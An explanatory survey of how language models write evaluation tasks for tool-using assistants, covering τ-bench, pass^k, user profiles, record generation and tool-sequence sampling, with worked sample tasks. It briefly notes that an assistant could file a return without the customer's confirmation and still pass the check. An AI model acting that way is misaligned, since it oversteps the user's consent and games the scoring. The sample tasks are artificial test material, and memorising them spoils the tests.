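# Hard Evaluation Tasks Written by Language Models for Tool-Using AI Assistants

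## What is a generated tool-use task, and why have a model write it?

A tool-using AI assistant is a language model that can act as well as write. Its developers give it tools, which are functions it can call with named arguments, to do things like search a calendar or issue a refund. Researchers measure the assistant's reliability with a benchmark, a set of automatically scored tasks. People usually wrote these tasks by hand, but language models now write many of them, including the user's request, the records it involves and the solution that a program uses for scoring.

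In one task from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service assistants, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions in the shop. The assistant looks up her account and her order. Shop policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she has to choose. The assistant works out that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and she chooses the return. The assistant then calls the tool `return_delivered_order_items` with the order number, the item number and her credit card as arguments. The call changes the order's status in the shop's database to "return requested", and the assistant tells her so.

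A second language model, the simulated user, plays Mei Davis, a fictional person, from a written brief. The brief covers what she wants, what she prefers if she can't have everything, and her circumstances and manner (in debt, sad, terse).

### The parts of a task

A task of this kind has five parts. The initial environment state is the set of records at the start of the run, which in the shop are 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The instruction is the request or, as with Mei Davis, the brief for the simulated user. The third part is the set of available tools, often with a policy document that the assistant must follow. The reference solution is a list of tool calls that does what the customer wants, and the gold tool sequence is the ordered list of tool names in that solution, without the arguments. The last part is the check, the code that determines whether a run succeeded.

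τ-bench uses a final-state check. When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the database that the reference solution would have left. For Mei Davis it also searches the assistant's messages for the figures 54.04 and 41.64, since she asked to know both. The assistant may look up whatever it likes, in any order, and phrase its replies as it pleases.

That freedom means the task's writer must ensure there is exactly one correct outcome. If the brief doesn't name a payment method, the simulated user may pick the credit card in one run and a gift card in the next, and a faultless assistant will fail half the time. The task includes Mei's preference for saving money to rule out a second acceptable outcome. The check also misses some misconduct. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant could break the policy by filing the return without asking Mei to confirm,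 and still pass. A well-written check can catch unwanted side effects, however. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), a test of office workflows from the automation company Zapier, includes conditions that fail an assistant for emailing the whole company when the task called for one recipient.

One success says little about an assistant that will handle thousands of customers, so Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of consistency. pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the share of tasks that an assistant solves in all of *k* independent attempts. If it solves a task in *c* out of *n* recorded attempts, the estimate for that task is

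$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

the fraction of all possible groups of *k* attempts in which every attempt succeeded. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks. Suppose an assistant tries three tasks four times each:

| Task | Successes in 4 attempts | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

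Task B scores 0.5 because three of the six ways to pick two of its four attempts avoid the failed one. Under an older measure, pass@k, a task counts as solved if *any* of the *k* attempts succeeds, and the same assistant would score 0.83 at *k* = 2. That measure suits a programmer who can run tests on ten candidate programs and keep the one that works, but not a customer, who gets one attempt.

In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61 percent of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25 percent on all of eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only about 2 percent of them eight times in a row (0.61 to the eighth power). So the model solved some tasks nearly always and others hardly ever.

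### Why people turned to generation

Writing a task means writing the request, setting up the records, deriving the solution, and checking that all three agree, which is the slow step. Yao and colleagues drafted each brief, ran an assistant on it, read the transcript, fixed any ambiguity they found, and repeated this until they found no more. They then ran each shop task more than 40 times and rechecked every one that had few or no successes.

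Other teams have reported how long their tasks took to make. *MCPMark* (2025) took three to five hours of an expert's time per task, even with AI agents helping. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), which simulates a software firm, took about 3,000 person-hours, with more than ten hours spent on some single tasks. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a test of web search, took at least 1,000 hours for 130 tasks, or nearly eight hours each, including the time spent on grading scripts.

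*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write 278 new tasks for the three domains of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with 50 for an airline, 114 for a shop and 114 for a telephone company. The preparatory stages cost about $10 per domain and each task about $2.50, for a total of $725. At MCPMark's pace, an expert would need roughly 830 to 1,400 hours to write 278 tasks. This comparison overstates the savings a little, because the $725 excludes the work of the researchers who designed the method, and the method started from existing tools, policies, databases and example tasks. But benchmarks become less useful over time, so the main attraction is that another 278 tasks would cost about the same $725.

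Test tasks soon become too easy to tell the leading models apart. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of telephone-company tasks in June 2025, and the best model it reported, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 49 percent of them. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* page, where the firm publishes its own test runs, is now 99.1 percent. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the telecom tasks in its overall index of model ability with a newer banking set that separates the leading models better. In September it replaced the banking set with AutomationBench, whose tasks were written by language models. Sierra, the company that made τ-bench, described reliable customer service by a model as "table stakes now" in its *Hyper-τ-bench* announcement.

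One of the airline tasks from Keren and colleagues began as a sequence of ten tool names: look up a customer, look up a reservation, search for one-stop flights, change the flights, list all airports, and so on, ending with a compensation certificate. Given that sequence, a model invented Liam Cohen, a Gold member with a delayed flight from San Francisco to New York and a second booking to Seattle, and wrote out what he should ask for at each step. A second call to the model produced the database records needed for the story. The story is mostly coherent, but it includes two requests that a person starting from a customer's problem would probably not have written. Liam asks for a list of all airports "for your future vacation planning" because the sequence included that tool, and he asks the assistant to recheck his membership before adding bags because the sequence included a second lookup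 of his profile.

### From written instructions to working environments

The practice grew out of training chat models. In *Self-Instruct* (December 2022), Yizhong Wang and colleagues showed a language model a few existing instructions, had it write new ones, and then trained it on the results. These tasks had no tools to call or records to change, so the model produced only text and was judged on that text.

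Generated tasks began to include tools the next year. *ToolAlpaca* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) took short descriptions of public web services, had ChatGPT write full documentation for them, and had language models play the user, the assistant that calls the tools, and the tools themselves. The team trained small models on the resulting 3,938 examples, which covered more than 400 services. No real service ran. When the assistant asked for the public holidays in Japan, a model made up a plausible reply, so a final-state check would have had nothing to inspect. *ToolLLM*, from the same year, used real services, with 16,464 functions by a later count, and produced over 126,000 examples, but it relied on ChatGPT for grading.

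Two 2024 projects made the scoring exact. *TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2024) chose a combination of tools and then had GPT-4 write a request to fit it, so the correct answer was known in advance. *Seal-Tools* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had ChatGPT invent the tools as well, producing 4,076 tools and some 14,000 requests. Both tests compare the tool calls a model proposes with the reference calls, name by name and argument by argument. This scoring is easy and objective, but it tests planning without execution. There are no records to change, so an assistant can't discover partway through a booking that the flight is full.

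τ-bench supplied the missing world in the same year, but with hand-written tasks; language models only helped to fill its databases. The two lines met in 2025. For the telecom tasks, Barres and colleagues had language models draft the databases, the tools and the tests for them, and then wrote small faults by hand, such as a phone stuck in airplane mode. Each fault came with code that creates it, a tool call that fixes it and a condition that confirms the fix. A program combined these into 2,285 tasks, of which the team kept 114.

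Since then, projects have generated whole environments. According to the survey of related work in *EnvSched* (2026), EnvFactory offers 85 executable environments, EnvScaler offers 191 with about 7,000 scenarios, and Agent World Model offers 1,000. All three sets were built for training.

### Training and testing

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes successful behavior more likely. This requires a starting state, an instruction, tools and a check. A benchmark requires the same things, so one pipeline can produce tasks for both training and benchmarking, though the standards for each differ. *Seal-Tools* was explicitly meant for both.

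A training pipeline can discard any doubtful task. The one in *CrossEnv* (2026) keeps a task only if the reference solution works when replayed and at least two of five attempts by an AI agent succeed. That makes sense for training, since a model learns little from a task it never solves. But the same filter would remove the hardest tasks from a test, and those are the ones that could distinguish between two strong assistants. A test therefore needs evidence that its tasks can be solved even when no unaided assistant has solved them.

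Running the reference solution provides only part of that evidence. The pipeline in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) requires the check to fail on the starting records and pass after the reference solution runs. This removes tasks that are already done and solutions that don't work. It can't detect an instruction that leaves out a necessary fact, because the reference solution already contains that fact. For example, the reference call will succeed even if nobody tells the assistant which credit card to use.

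Mistakes also do more harm in a test than in training, where a few bad tasks among thousands mostly waste computing time. If a 100-task benchmark contains four impossible tasks, they account for a tenth of the failures of an assistant that fails 40 tasks, but half the failures of one that fails eight. The ranking of the best assistants then depends partly on luck. Benchmarks carefully written by people have such errors too. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* release of March 2026 included repairs to the older airline, shop and telecom tasks, many of them prompted by outside audits that had found wrong expected actions and ambiguous requests. A generator that writes hundreds of tasks in a day can produce faulty ones faster than anyone can read them. Shepard and Salimans say that AutomationBench was too large to review every task by hand, and that they inspected samples.

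### Validity, difficulty and coverage

Keren and colleagues propose three properties by which to judge a benchmark for tool-using assistants.

A task is valid if a program can decide whether a run succeeded, and if an assistant that knows only what the instruction and the user reveal can reach the target state from the starting records.

Difficulty here means the power to separate better assistants from worse ones, so a test that everyone fails is as useless as one that everyone passes. AutomationBench was nearly too hard at its release in April 2026, when the top two models scored 9.9 and 9.6 percent. By September, on a later version, Artificial Analysis found a much more useful spread: GPT-6 Astra fully completed 41.6 percent of the workflows, Claude Fable 5.1 32.1 percent and Claude Opus 5 28.3 percent. Generated tasks are not automatically difficult. Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026)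 argue in *AutoGym* that tasks written in a single pass tend to be hard only in their wording, and that models about as capable as the one that wrote them solve them anyway. They count a task as easy for a model if its average score over eight attempts is at least 0.8. By that measure, 90 percent of a sample of Agent World Model's tasks were easy for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 66 percent of tasks written by human experts.

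Coverage is how much of the possible tool use the tasks exercise. Keren and colleagues measure it on the gold tool sequences and ignore the wording, because customers with different stories may all need the same two calls. The 50 older, human-written airline tasks contain only 30 distinct sequences.

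## How do user profiles and environment states shape a task?

If someone asks a language model to write a hard task for an assistant with calendar, email and payment tools, and gives it no other information, the model will probably write about moving a meeting and notifying the attendees. If asked again, it will probably write something similar, because it tends to produce likely continuations of its prompt and the prompt hasn't changed. Sampling words more randomly doesn't solve this. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) cites earlier evidence that doing so leaves the underlying sentence templates no more varied. Asking for a "hard" task doesn't help much either, because specific obstacles make a task hard, such as a double booking or a superseded invoice, and the model has no records in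 which to place them.

Researchers therefore bring in variety from outside the model. A program samples facts about a user, adds a set of records, and has the model write a task around them. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) illustrates the effect with a creative task, in which models list a wider range of uses for a tin can when the prompt assigns them a persona. In a tool-use task, the assistant also has to look up the sampled facts, and they determine which outcome is correct, as Mei Davis's wish to save money did.

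### From a profile to a request

The usual procedure is to sample a user profile, sample or generate the records, check that the profile and records agree, and then have the model write a request that this user could make given these records.

*ToolSpectrum* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models choose tools to suit the user. To build the user profiles, the team drew age, height and weight from normal distributions and picked attributes such as gender and profession at random from lists. GPT-4o turned random combinations of keywords into sentences about interests and habits. Separate draws could produce impossible people, such as a twelve-year-old surgeon, so GPT-4o also scored each profile from 1 to 10 for coherence. The team discarded profiles that scored below 8 and read the rest.

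Records take more planning because they refer to one another. *ARE* (2025) describes simulated phones, each with contents derived from a single persona, such as a retired French physics professor or a Chinese professional athlete. *Gaia2* (2026), a test that runs on ARE, fills the contacts first. A model then writes the calendar one week at a time, using a summary of the previous week. Before the model writes emails, a program fetches the contacts so that the people in the emails match them. *Claw-Anything* (2026), a test of always-on personal assistants, starts from a rough persona and simulates events in that person's life. Each event adds records to the applications and updates the profile, which helps keep the records and profile consistent.

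In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a model the finished records and told it to write the request using only people and things in them. The request could not mention internal identifiers or tool names. The model also had to supply a plan of tool calls. The team ran the plan on the records and revised the task if the plan failed.

### A worked example

In a small invented example, the program draws the profile of Priya Raman, 41, who runs a touring theater company in Leeds, cycles to work and writes short messages. It also draws two standing preferences, that she takes no calls before 10:00 and that she pays suppliers from the business account. The assistant can read both in her settings. The task is set on Tuesday, March 10, and a model fills three applications with twelve records.

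| Application | Record |
|---|---|
| Calendar | Thursday, March 12, 10:00–12:00: rehearsal |
| Calendar | Thursday, March 12, 14:00–15:00: call with the insurer |
| Calendar | Friday, March 13, 15:00–16:00: dentist |
| Email | March 2, Tomas Novak: invoice for lighting, £480 |
| Email | March 4, Tomas Novak: corrected invoice, £430 before the deposit, replaces the first |
| Email | March 6, Tomas Reid: invoice for van hire, £210 |
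| Email | March 8, costume shop: newsletter |
| Email | March 9, Tomas Novak: would like an hour's call on Thursday, free 9:00–10:00 and 14:00–16:00 |
| Payments | Saved payee: Tomas Novak |
| Payments | Saved payee: Tomas Reid |
| Payments | March 3: £150 to Tomas Novak from the business account, lighting deposit |
| Payments | Balances: business £1,900, personal £640 |

The model then writes Priya's request: "Pay Tomas what I still owe him for the lighting, and send him an invite for the call he wants on Thursday."

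The reference solution has five calls. `search_email("Tomas")` returns messages from both men, and the word "lighting" identifies Novak. `list_payments("Tomas Novak")` shows the deposit, so Priya owes £430 − £150 = £280. `list_events("2026-03-12")` shows the insurer's call at 14:00. Novak's 9:00 slot is too early for Priya, which leaves 15:00 to 16:00. The assistant then calls `send_payment` with Novak, £280 and the business account, and `create_event` with the 15:00 to 16:00 slot and Novak as the guest.

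The final-state check requires exactly one new payment, with that payee, amount and account, and exactly one new event, with that time and guest. Nothing else in the calendar or the payments may change. The check ignores the event's title and the payment's reference line, which Priya did not specify.

Six details make the task harder, each by making a particular mistake possible:

| Detail | Mistake |
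|---|---|
| Corrected invoice | Paying £330, from the old total |
| Deposit | Paying £430 |
| Second Tomas | Paying the wrong man |
| Insurer's call | Booking 14:00 |
| No calls before 10:00 | Booking 9:00 |
| Suppliers paid from the business account | Paying from the personal account |

Five of these change the right answer. The second Tomas doesn't, but he makes a wrong answer possible. The £640 in the personal account also matters a little, because if the account held only £100, a mistaken payment from it would fail and the error message would alert the assistant to its mistake.

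Removing Priya's age, her city, her bicycle, the rehearsal, the dentist and the newsletter would change neither the right answer nor the tempting wrong ones. Such details can still make a task harder when there are many of them. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a test of long tasks across many applications, notes that a folder with one relevant file is easier to work with than a folder of ten mixed files, though the instruction is nearly identical. If the search for "Tomas" returned sixty messages, the assistant could easily miss the correction.

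None of these details changes the gold tool sequence. A version of the task with one Tomas, one invoice and an empty Thursday could use the same five tools in the same order, and the two versions would count as one pattern under Keren and colleagues' measure of coverage. The records can therefore make a task much harder without adding required calls.

### Four designs

In *ToolSpectrum*, the user's profile helps determine which tool is correct. The test covers 23 apps in nine domains, including apps that do the same job, such as Amazon and its cheaper competitor Temu. GPT-4o wrote each request from a function's parameters, such as the item, payment method and address. It then wrote the reference call, given the request and a profile, an environment or both. The environment consists of circumstances such as the weather and network connection, plus the apps' policies, all of which are included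 in the assistant's prompt. In one task, an unemployed man with a monthly income below 3,000 wants to buy toner. The reference answer uses the discount shop Pinduoduo and sorts the results by price, but the tested model chose the more expensive Tmall and sorted by quality.

Sometimes the correct output is "None" because no tool call is permitted, as when a 17-year-old student asks for a watch worth more than $10,000. Such a task needs an exact policy, but Cheng and colleagues give the age limit as 18 in one passage and 10 in another, and a limit of 10 would allow the purchase.

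The 1,000 tasks divide into 450 that depend on the profile, 220 that depend on the environment and 330 that depend on both. Cheng and colleagues score the choice of app by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missing and wrong answers. GPT-4o scored 0.80 with a profile, 0.81 with an environment and 0.32 with both. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of combining conditions, and many of the errors they examined were policy violations. But GPT-4o also wrote the reference answers, so its poor agreement with them may mean that some tasks have more than one defensible answer. The team removed 21.8 percent of the data for low scores, but GPT-4o gave those scores as well.

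Yang and colleagues vary the records instead. They generated starting states at three densities for each of 59 simulated applications. A *sparse* state has at least two collections of records, most with one or two entries. A *balanced* state has several collections with three to five entries each. A *crowded* state has at least five entries in every major collection and more cross-references between collections, and is meant for tasks that require the assistant to filter and compare. Even the crowded states can be modest in scale, with the smallest about the size of Priya's inbox.

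*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRUSTEE, a training system in which a language model invents the tools' replies during the conversation, so no stored records exist. TRUSTEE varies the user by combining each of three levels of expertise (expert, beginner, novice) with each of three degrees of ambiguity in the opening request (clear, somewhat ambiguous, highly ambiguous). The generator's prompt describes the two as independent, since an expert can make a vague request and a novice a clear one. For example, an accountant might write "sort out the Novak balance" and leave the assistant to work out what she means, while someone who has never made a bank transfer might give the payee and the amount in full but need every step explained.

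TRUSTEE doesn't visit all nine combinations equally. A single difficulty number *D*, from 1 to 100, rises as the trained model improves, and the program converts it into a level of expertise:

$$\text{level} = \lfloor 0.02\,D \rfloor$$

The user is an expert up to *D* = 49, a beginner from 50 to 99 and a novice only at 100. Ambiguity also rises with *D*, so experts would tend to make clear requests and novices vague ones. To weaken this link, the program gives each task a 50 percent chance of random settings within the current difficulty.

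Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *AGENTMERCURY*, build the whole environment first. Their pipeline, which is also for training, starts from a short business scenario and builds a company in stages. It defines the company's identity, then the software services the company uses and how they connect, then the layout of the databases behind them, then the starting records, and finally a set of rules that should hold across services. Each stage depends on earlier ones, so the records fit the software and the rules fit the records. A rule might require an invoice in the billing system for every deal closed in the customer database. The assistant has to create that invoice because the software doesn't. It can find the rule in a company document if it looks, and a hidden version of the rule is used for scoring.

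After the company is built, a task generator adds a few records, writes a request and lists the conditions that a correct run must meet. Jeong and Yoon drew 43,300 tasks from 4,326 companies this way, about ten per company. On average, a task involves 2.9 services and has 5.4 conditions. Because the work already exists when the model writes the request, this order avoids the unmotivated requests that can come from starting with a tool sequence, like Liam Cohen's wish for a list of airports. But the company isn't designed to make any particular task hard. Training on these tasks raised a small model's score (Qwen3.5-4B) from 12.3 to 15.7 percent on a separate test of office work. Jeong and Yoon compare the trained model only with the untrained one, not with one trained on environments built around tasks, so their results don't show whether the order of construction caused the gain.

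### What goes wrong

A profile may have no effect on the solution. Without her two preferences, nothing in Priya's profile would change the solution, and a thousand such profiles would yield only variants of one task. One can test whether a profile matters by swapping in another and deriving the solution again. Jeong and Yoon assign each task one of six job roles, and their audit found that the texts of the tasks do not group by role. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), which tests how faithfully a model plays a given person, prevents the problem by starting with a trait. Its generator then draws a complete persona that has the trait and builds an everyday errand in which the trait should change what the person does.

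When the right answer depends on the user's profile, the link between person and answer may be a stereotype. Kambhatla and colleagues cite several studies in which persona prompts led models to flatten or caricature the groups they described. The coherence filter in *ToolSpectrum* can add to this risk. One of its criteria is that preferences should fit demographics, so that people with high incomes have the buying habits expected of them, and the profile of a rich bargain-hunter might score below 8 and be removed. The toner task has a similar weakness, because its reference answer puts price first on the basis of the man's income. Priya's preferences are safer to use in a test because she states them.

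Records can also contradict each other by accident. *Gaia2* lists some inconsistencies that its method doesn't prevent: a message sent when the sender's calendar shows them as busy, two people who are close in one application and distant in another, and a message that mentions a photo missing from the file system. An assistant that notices one may stop to ask about it and lose credit. *MyPCBench* (2026), a test set on one fictional person's computer, reduces this risk by generating events instead of separate records. A single dinner plan produces the restaurant reservation, card charge, calendar entry, browser history and chat thread. Deliberate contradictions are kept in a separate list so that the developers can distinguish them from errors. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) generates a person's computer day by day, and the model that plans each day must first read the actual records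 from previous days.

Even strong models struggle to keep applications consistent with one another. Jeong and Yoon had several models write company worlds from 30 short briefs and ran each world through 12 automatic validators. GPT-5.4 passed on 66.7 percent of the briefs. In ten of the 30, it wrote a rule that was meant to span services, but the trigger and required result were both in the same service. A world with this fault looks well formed, and the fault was found only by running the validators.

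The last common fault is a missing fact that the assistant needs and can't find. If Novak's corrected invoice didn't include the words "before the deposit", the £430 might already allow for the £150 he had received a day earlier, so £280 and £430 would both be reasonable payments. The reference solution would still run and pass its check. A simulated user can supply the missing fact only if the user's brief contains it. In *STT-Arena* (2026), a test in which conditions change during the task, the simulated user reveals withheld details when the assistant asks directly but may not invent any. *STT-Arena* also includes deliberately impossible tasks, which it scores separately. The assistant passes these if it recognizes that no permitted solution exists and tells the user so.

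### Generation with and without profiles

The most careful comparison comes from car search, where each task is only a single query. In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026) started from structured searches, with fields such as make, price limit and mileage, and had six language models phrase them as shoppers' queries. They used a plain prompt and eight others, which added a personality, vague adjectives, a sentence form, a combination of these, or a demographic profile. They trained a small model on each of the nine resulting sets to turn queries back into search fields, and tested it on 1,214 queries written by people. The plain set gave the worst result, an F1 of 76.0 out of 100, while the other eight ranged from 76.9 to 79.6.

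The added variety came with errors. All the trained models failed on the same 927 generated queries, and a panel of three language models judged 37 percent of those unfaithful to the original search, mostly because they left out a constraint. That share was lowest for personality alone (28 percent) and highest for the four prompts that set a sentence form (38 to 42 percent). A missing constraint spoils one training example in car search, but in a tool-use test it removes a fact that the assistant needs. Conditioning also didn't always make the queries more realistic. Queries conditioned on personality, adjectives or both were further from the site's real traffic than those from the plain prompt.

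Making a persona more detailed adds little variety. Kambhatla and colleagues had models answer 100 creative-writing prompts with no persona, with a short one ("a PR manager") and with a detailed one. They measured variety partly by how much a compression program could shrink the answers, since repetitive text shrinks more. For DeepSeek-V3, the compression ratio fell from 2.36 without a persona to 2.30 with a short one and 2.27 with a detailed one. A word limit with no persona lowered it to 2.29. They also found that existing instruction sets written by models from personas were more repetitive than those written by people.

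Evidence from tool use itself is more limited, and it concerns training. When Tang and colleagues hid the persona from the models that ran TRUSTEE's simulation, the trained assistant's score on multi-turn tool use fell from 46.4 to 43.1, which is within the higher score's margin of error. The generator still wrote the tasks from personas, so this comparison measures the persona's effect on the conversation, not on the task. When they kept the user at the hardest setting throughout training, the score dropped to 32.8, below the untrained model's 39.9. In *PersonaForge* (2026), another system for training on simulated users, removing the user's connected memories lowered a combined score from 80.3 to 78.9 percent, and removing flaws and traits lowered it to 78.2.

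None of these experiments generates the same tool-use test with and without profiles. The effect of the records is also poorly measured. Yang and colleagues built states at three densities but broke down their main results by the user's behavior, so how a crowded state affects performance remains unknown. A direct experiment would keep Priya's request and its solution fixed and vary only the number of other records.

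## How does combining tools and tool categories set difficulty?

Extra records in Priya's inbox make her request harder without changing the five calls that fulfill it. A generator can also make a task harder by requiring more calls, choosing calls that change records instead of only reading them, or making each call depend on the result of an earlier one. Keren and colleagues call this structural difficulty and distinguish it from interaction difficulty, which comes from vague requests, misleading records and uncooperative users.

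Structural difficulty suits automatic generation because a program can set it by picking the tools before the language model writes a request that needs them. But for most sets of tools, no one would make a request that needs them all.

### Drawing several services at once

Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) introduced an early scheme in *ToolLLM*. They built a large training set and some tests from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for web services. Each service offers several functions that an assistant can call. The team kept 3,451 services after removing broken ones. The marketplace sorts services into 49 broad categories, such as sports and finance, and into more than 500 narrower collections, such as database services. A collection can include services from several categories.

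The team generated three types of request. For type I1, a program takes one service at a time, and ChatGPT writes requests for its functions. For I2, the program picks two to five services from one category and up to three functions from each. For I3, it does the same within one collection. ChatGPT reads the documentation for the sampled functions, writes requests and lists the functions each needs. The team discarded requests that listed functions outside the sample, and kept 87,413 of type I1, 84,815 of I2 and 25,251 of I3.

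ChatGPT did better on I2 requests, which involve several services, than on I1 requests, which involve one. It passed 37.8 percent of I1 requests, 40.6 percent of I2 and 27.6 percent of I3. With a search method that let it abandon a failing line of calls and try another, it passed 58.0, 70.6 and 62.8 percent, and I1 had the lowest pass rate of the three.

The sampling method may explain this. Drawing functions from five services limits which functions a request can use, but it doesn't require the request to use them all or connect them. Someone can ask for tomorrow's weather and last night's football scores in one message, and the assistant can handle each separately. Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis*, later analyzed the ToolLLM examples and found an average of 2.36 calls per example, but only 0.31 dependencies between calls.

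### Tool graphs

For TaskBench, Shen and colleagues built a tool graph in which each tool is a node and an arrow runs from one tool to another if the second can follow the first. In two of the three domains, the second tool must accept the type of output that the first produces. For example, a tool that rewrites text can follow one that describes a video in words. The multimedia graph has 40 tools and 449 arrows.

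A program then selects a piece of the graph with up to ten tools. The piece can be a single node, a chain in which each tool feeds the next, or a directed acyclic graph, which has no loops but lets a tool use results from several earlier tools or supply several later ones. GPT-4 writes a request that matches the piece, then fills in the arguments. Given six tools for captioning, rewriting, video generation, audio generation, editing and sharing, it wrote a request to turn a landscape video into anime, dub it with a story and post it on TikTok.

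GPT-4 wrote more natural and more complex requests when it was given arrows along with the tools. Three experts rated samples from 1 to 5, and these requests averaged 3.89 for naturalness and 4.01 for complexity. The averages were 3.44 and 3.27 when GPT-4 was given the same kind of tool sets without arrows, and 2.18 and 2.01 when it chose the tools itself.

However, matching types don't guarantee a sensible purpose. Shen and colleagues list a faulty request that starts with an enthusiastic comment about a training video. The assistant has to analyze the comment's sentiment, expand the comment, find the video and speed it up, which hardly anyone would want done.

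The third domain, everyday services such as shopping and web search, has 40 tools and 1,560 arrows (40 × 39), so every tool can follow every other. GPT-4's plans matched the reference arrows well in this domain's chains (an F1 of 83.5 out of 100) but poorly in its branching graphs (42.0). In the other two domains, it did about equally well on both. If the tools could run in any order, GPT-4 may not be able to tell from the request which order the reference solution uses. The low score on branching graphs may therefore come from arbitrary reference answers rather than real difficulty.

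### Learning which sequences make sense

An assistant with 14 tools can make seven calls in $14^7$, or about 105 million, different sequences. Most are useless. A call may need something that no earlier call supplied, or act on something that an earlier call removed, such as changing the flights on a canceled reservation. In other sequences, each call may work, but the calls together serve no purpose. When Keren and colleagues drew airline tools uniformly at random, a language model judged only 6.7 percent of the sequences plausible, meaning that a realistic request could lead to them.

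Their method, TASTE, learns to draw better sequences. It uses a trigram model, in which the probability of the next tool depends only on the two tools before it. The model is contrastive, because it keeps two tables of counts. $C^+$ records how often each tool followed each pair in plausible sequences, and $C^-$ does the same for implausible ones. For a tool $t$ after a context $c$ (the previous two tools), the model calculates

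$$S^{\pm}(t \mid c) = \frac{C^{\pm}(c,t) + \lambda_0}{\sum_{t'} C^{\pm}(c,t') + |\mathcal{T}|\,\lambda_0}, \qquad P(t \mid c) \propto \left(\frac{S^{+}(t \mid c)}{S^{-}(t \mid c)^{\lambda_{\text{neg}}}}\right)^{T(k)}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the number of tools. The constant $\lambda_0$, set to 0.1, keeps a tool with no counts from having zero probability. The weight on negative evidence, $\lambda_{\text{neg}}$, is 1. The exponent $T(k)$ depends on the number of attempts so far, *k*.

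An example shows why the second table helps. Suppose there are 14 tools, and the last two calls looked up a reservation and canceled it. Suppose also that this context has occurred 20 times in plausible sequences and 10 times at the faulty points of implausible ones.

| Next tool | $C^+$ | $C^-$ | $S^+/S^-$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a compensation certificate | 12 | 1 | 5.86 |
| A tool not yet seen in this position | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
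| Change the flights on the reservation | 0 | 8 | 0.0066 |

A model that counted only successes would give the last two rows the same probability. With an exponent of 1, the contrastive model is 81 times as likely to pick the unseen tool as to change the flights, so it can explore new combinations without repeating known mistakes.

The training works as follows:

1. A language model judges the gold tool sequences of the existing human-written tasks, and the program adds them to the tables.
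2. The program draws a length of up to 15 calls and builds a new sequence one tool at a time.
3. The language model judges whether the sequence is plausible. If it isn't, the model names the calls at fault.
4. A plausible sequence adds all its trigrams to $C^+$. An implausible one adds to $C^-$ only the trigrams that end at a faulty call.
5. The program returns to step 2, for 3,000 attempts in all.

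The exponent starts at 3 and falls to about 1.3. A high exponent exaggerates the differences between tools, so the sampler stays close to known patterns at first and departs from them more often later.

In the airline domain, the judge accepted 16.7 percent of sequences when the sampler had only the counts from existing tasks, and 86.7 percent after training. The negative table added 10 percentage points to the acceptance rate after 400 attempts and 20 after 800. Keren and colleagues then drew 2,000 distinct sequences, selected a varied subset and had a model write a task for each.

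These acceptance rates are tentative because they cover one domain, are consistent with samples of as few as 30 sequences, and come from the same judge whose verdicts trained the sampler. A trigram model also bases each call on only the previous two, so it can't account for a reservation the customer canceled five calls earlier. The judge therefore checks the selected sequences again. But it is given only the tools' names, not a customer with a reason to need them, so it can pass a sequence that leads to an implausible request, such as Liam Cohen's for a list of airports.

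### Walking through observed calls

Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSpace*, rely on observed calls and execution where TASTE relies on a model's judgment. They collected more than 200,000 records of AI agents using tools. Many of the agents worked with real services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting assistants to software. A program examines each pair of consecutive calls and draws an arrow between them in three cases:

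- **Data:** the second call uses a value that the first one returned, such as a message's number.
- **State:** the first call changes an object, and the second reads or changes the same object.
- **Retry:** the first call fails, the agent switches to another tool, and that call succeeds.

The rules exclude coincidences, such as two calls that both contain the setting `limit=10`. The resulting graph covers 2,042 tools and has 77,760 nodes, one for each combination of tool and argument pattern. Data arrows make up 69 percent of the connections, state arrows 25 percent and retry arrows 6 percent.

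Each arrow also has a weight, which is the share of the first node's occurrences that the second node immediately follows. If an email search occurs 200 times and opening a message comes next 90 times, the weight is 0.45. The program then groups tightly connected tools into 804 environments, such as Gmail or Salesforce, which correspond roughly to tool categories. It creates a database only for environments where a tool can change something, and reuses recorded replies for the rest.

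To build a task, the program sets a chain length *L* and a number of environments *K*, and starts from one node and a saved state of the records. It lists the possible next calls and removes any whose arguments it can't fill from earlier replies or the current records. It then draws one of the remaining calls at random, in proportion to their weights. If two calls remain, with weights of 0.45 and 0.15, it picks the first 75 percent of the time. The program runs the call. If the call fails, or doesn't affect the records as the arrow implies, the program restores the previous state and draws another. The walk ends when the chain has *L* calls and covers *K* environments. One walk in the project's demonstration made 28 calls in six environments and backtracked twice.

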